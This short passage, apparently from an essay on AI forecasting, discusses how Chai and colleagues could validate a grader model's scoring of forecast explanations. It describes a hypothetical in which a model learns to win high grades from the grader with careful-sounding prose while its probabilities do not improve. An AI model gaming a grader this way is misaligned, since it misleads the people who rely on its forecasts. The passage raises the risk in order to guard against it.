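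Chai and colleagues could use short-range outcomes to check that their grading helped. With a forecast for 2056, a model could learn to earn high grades from GLM-5.2 by writing careful paragraphs about shipping lines and deeper channels, and nobody would know whether its probabilities had improved. A developer could first use the same grading on written explanations from old long-range forecasts, and check whether the explanations with higher grades came with more accurate forecasts. Few such explanations survive, and the grader would have to judge them without using what it knows about the outcomes.
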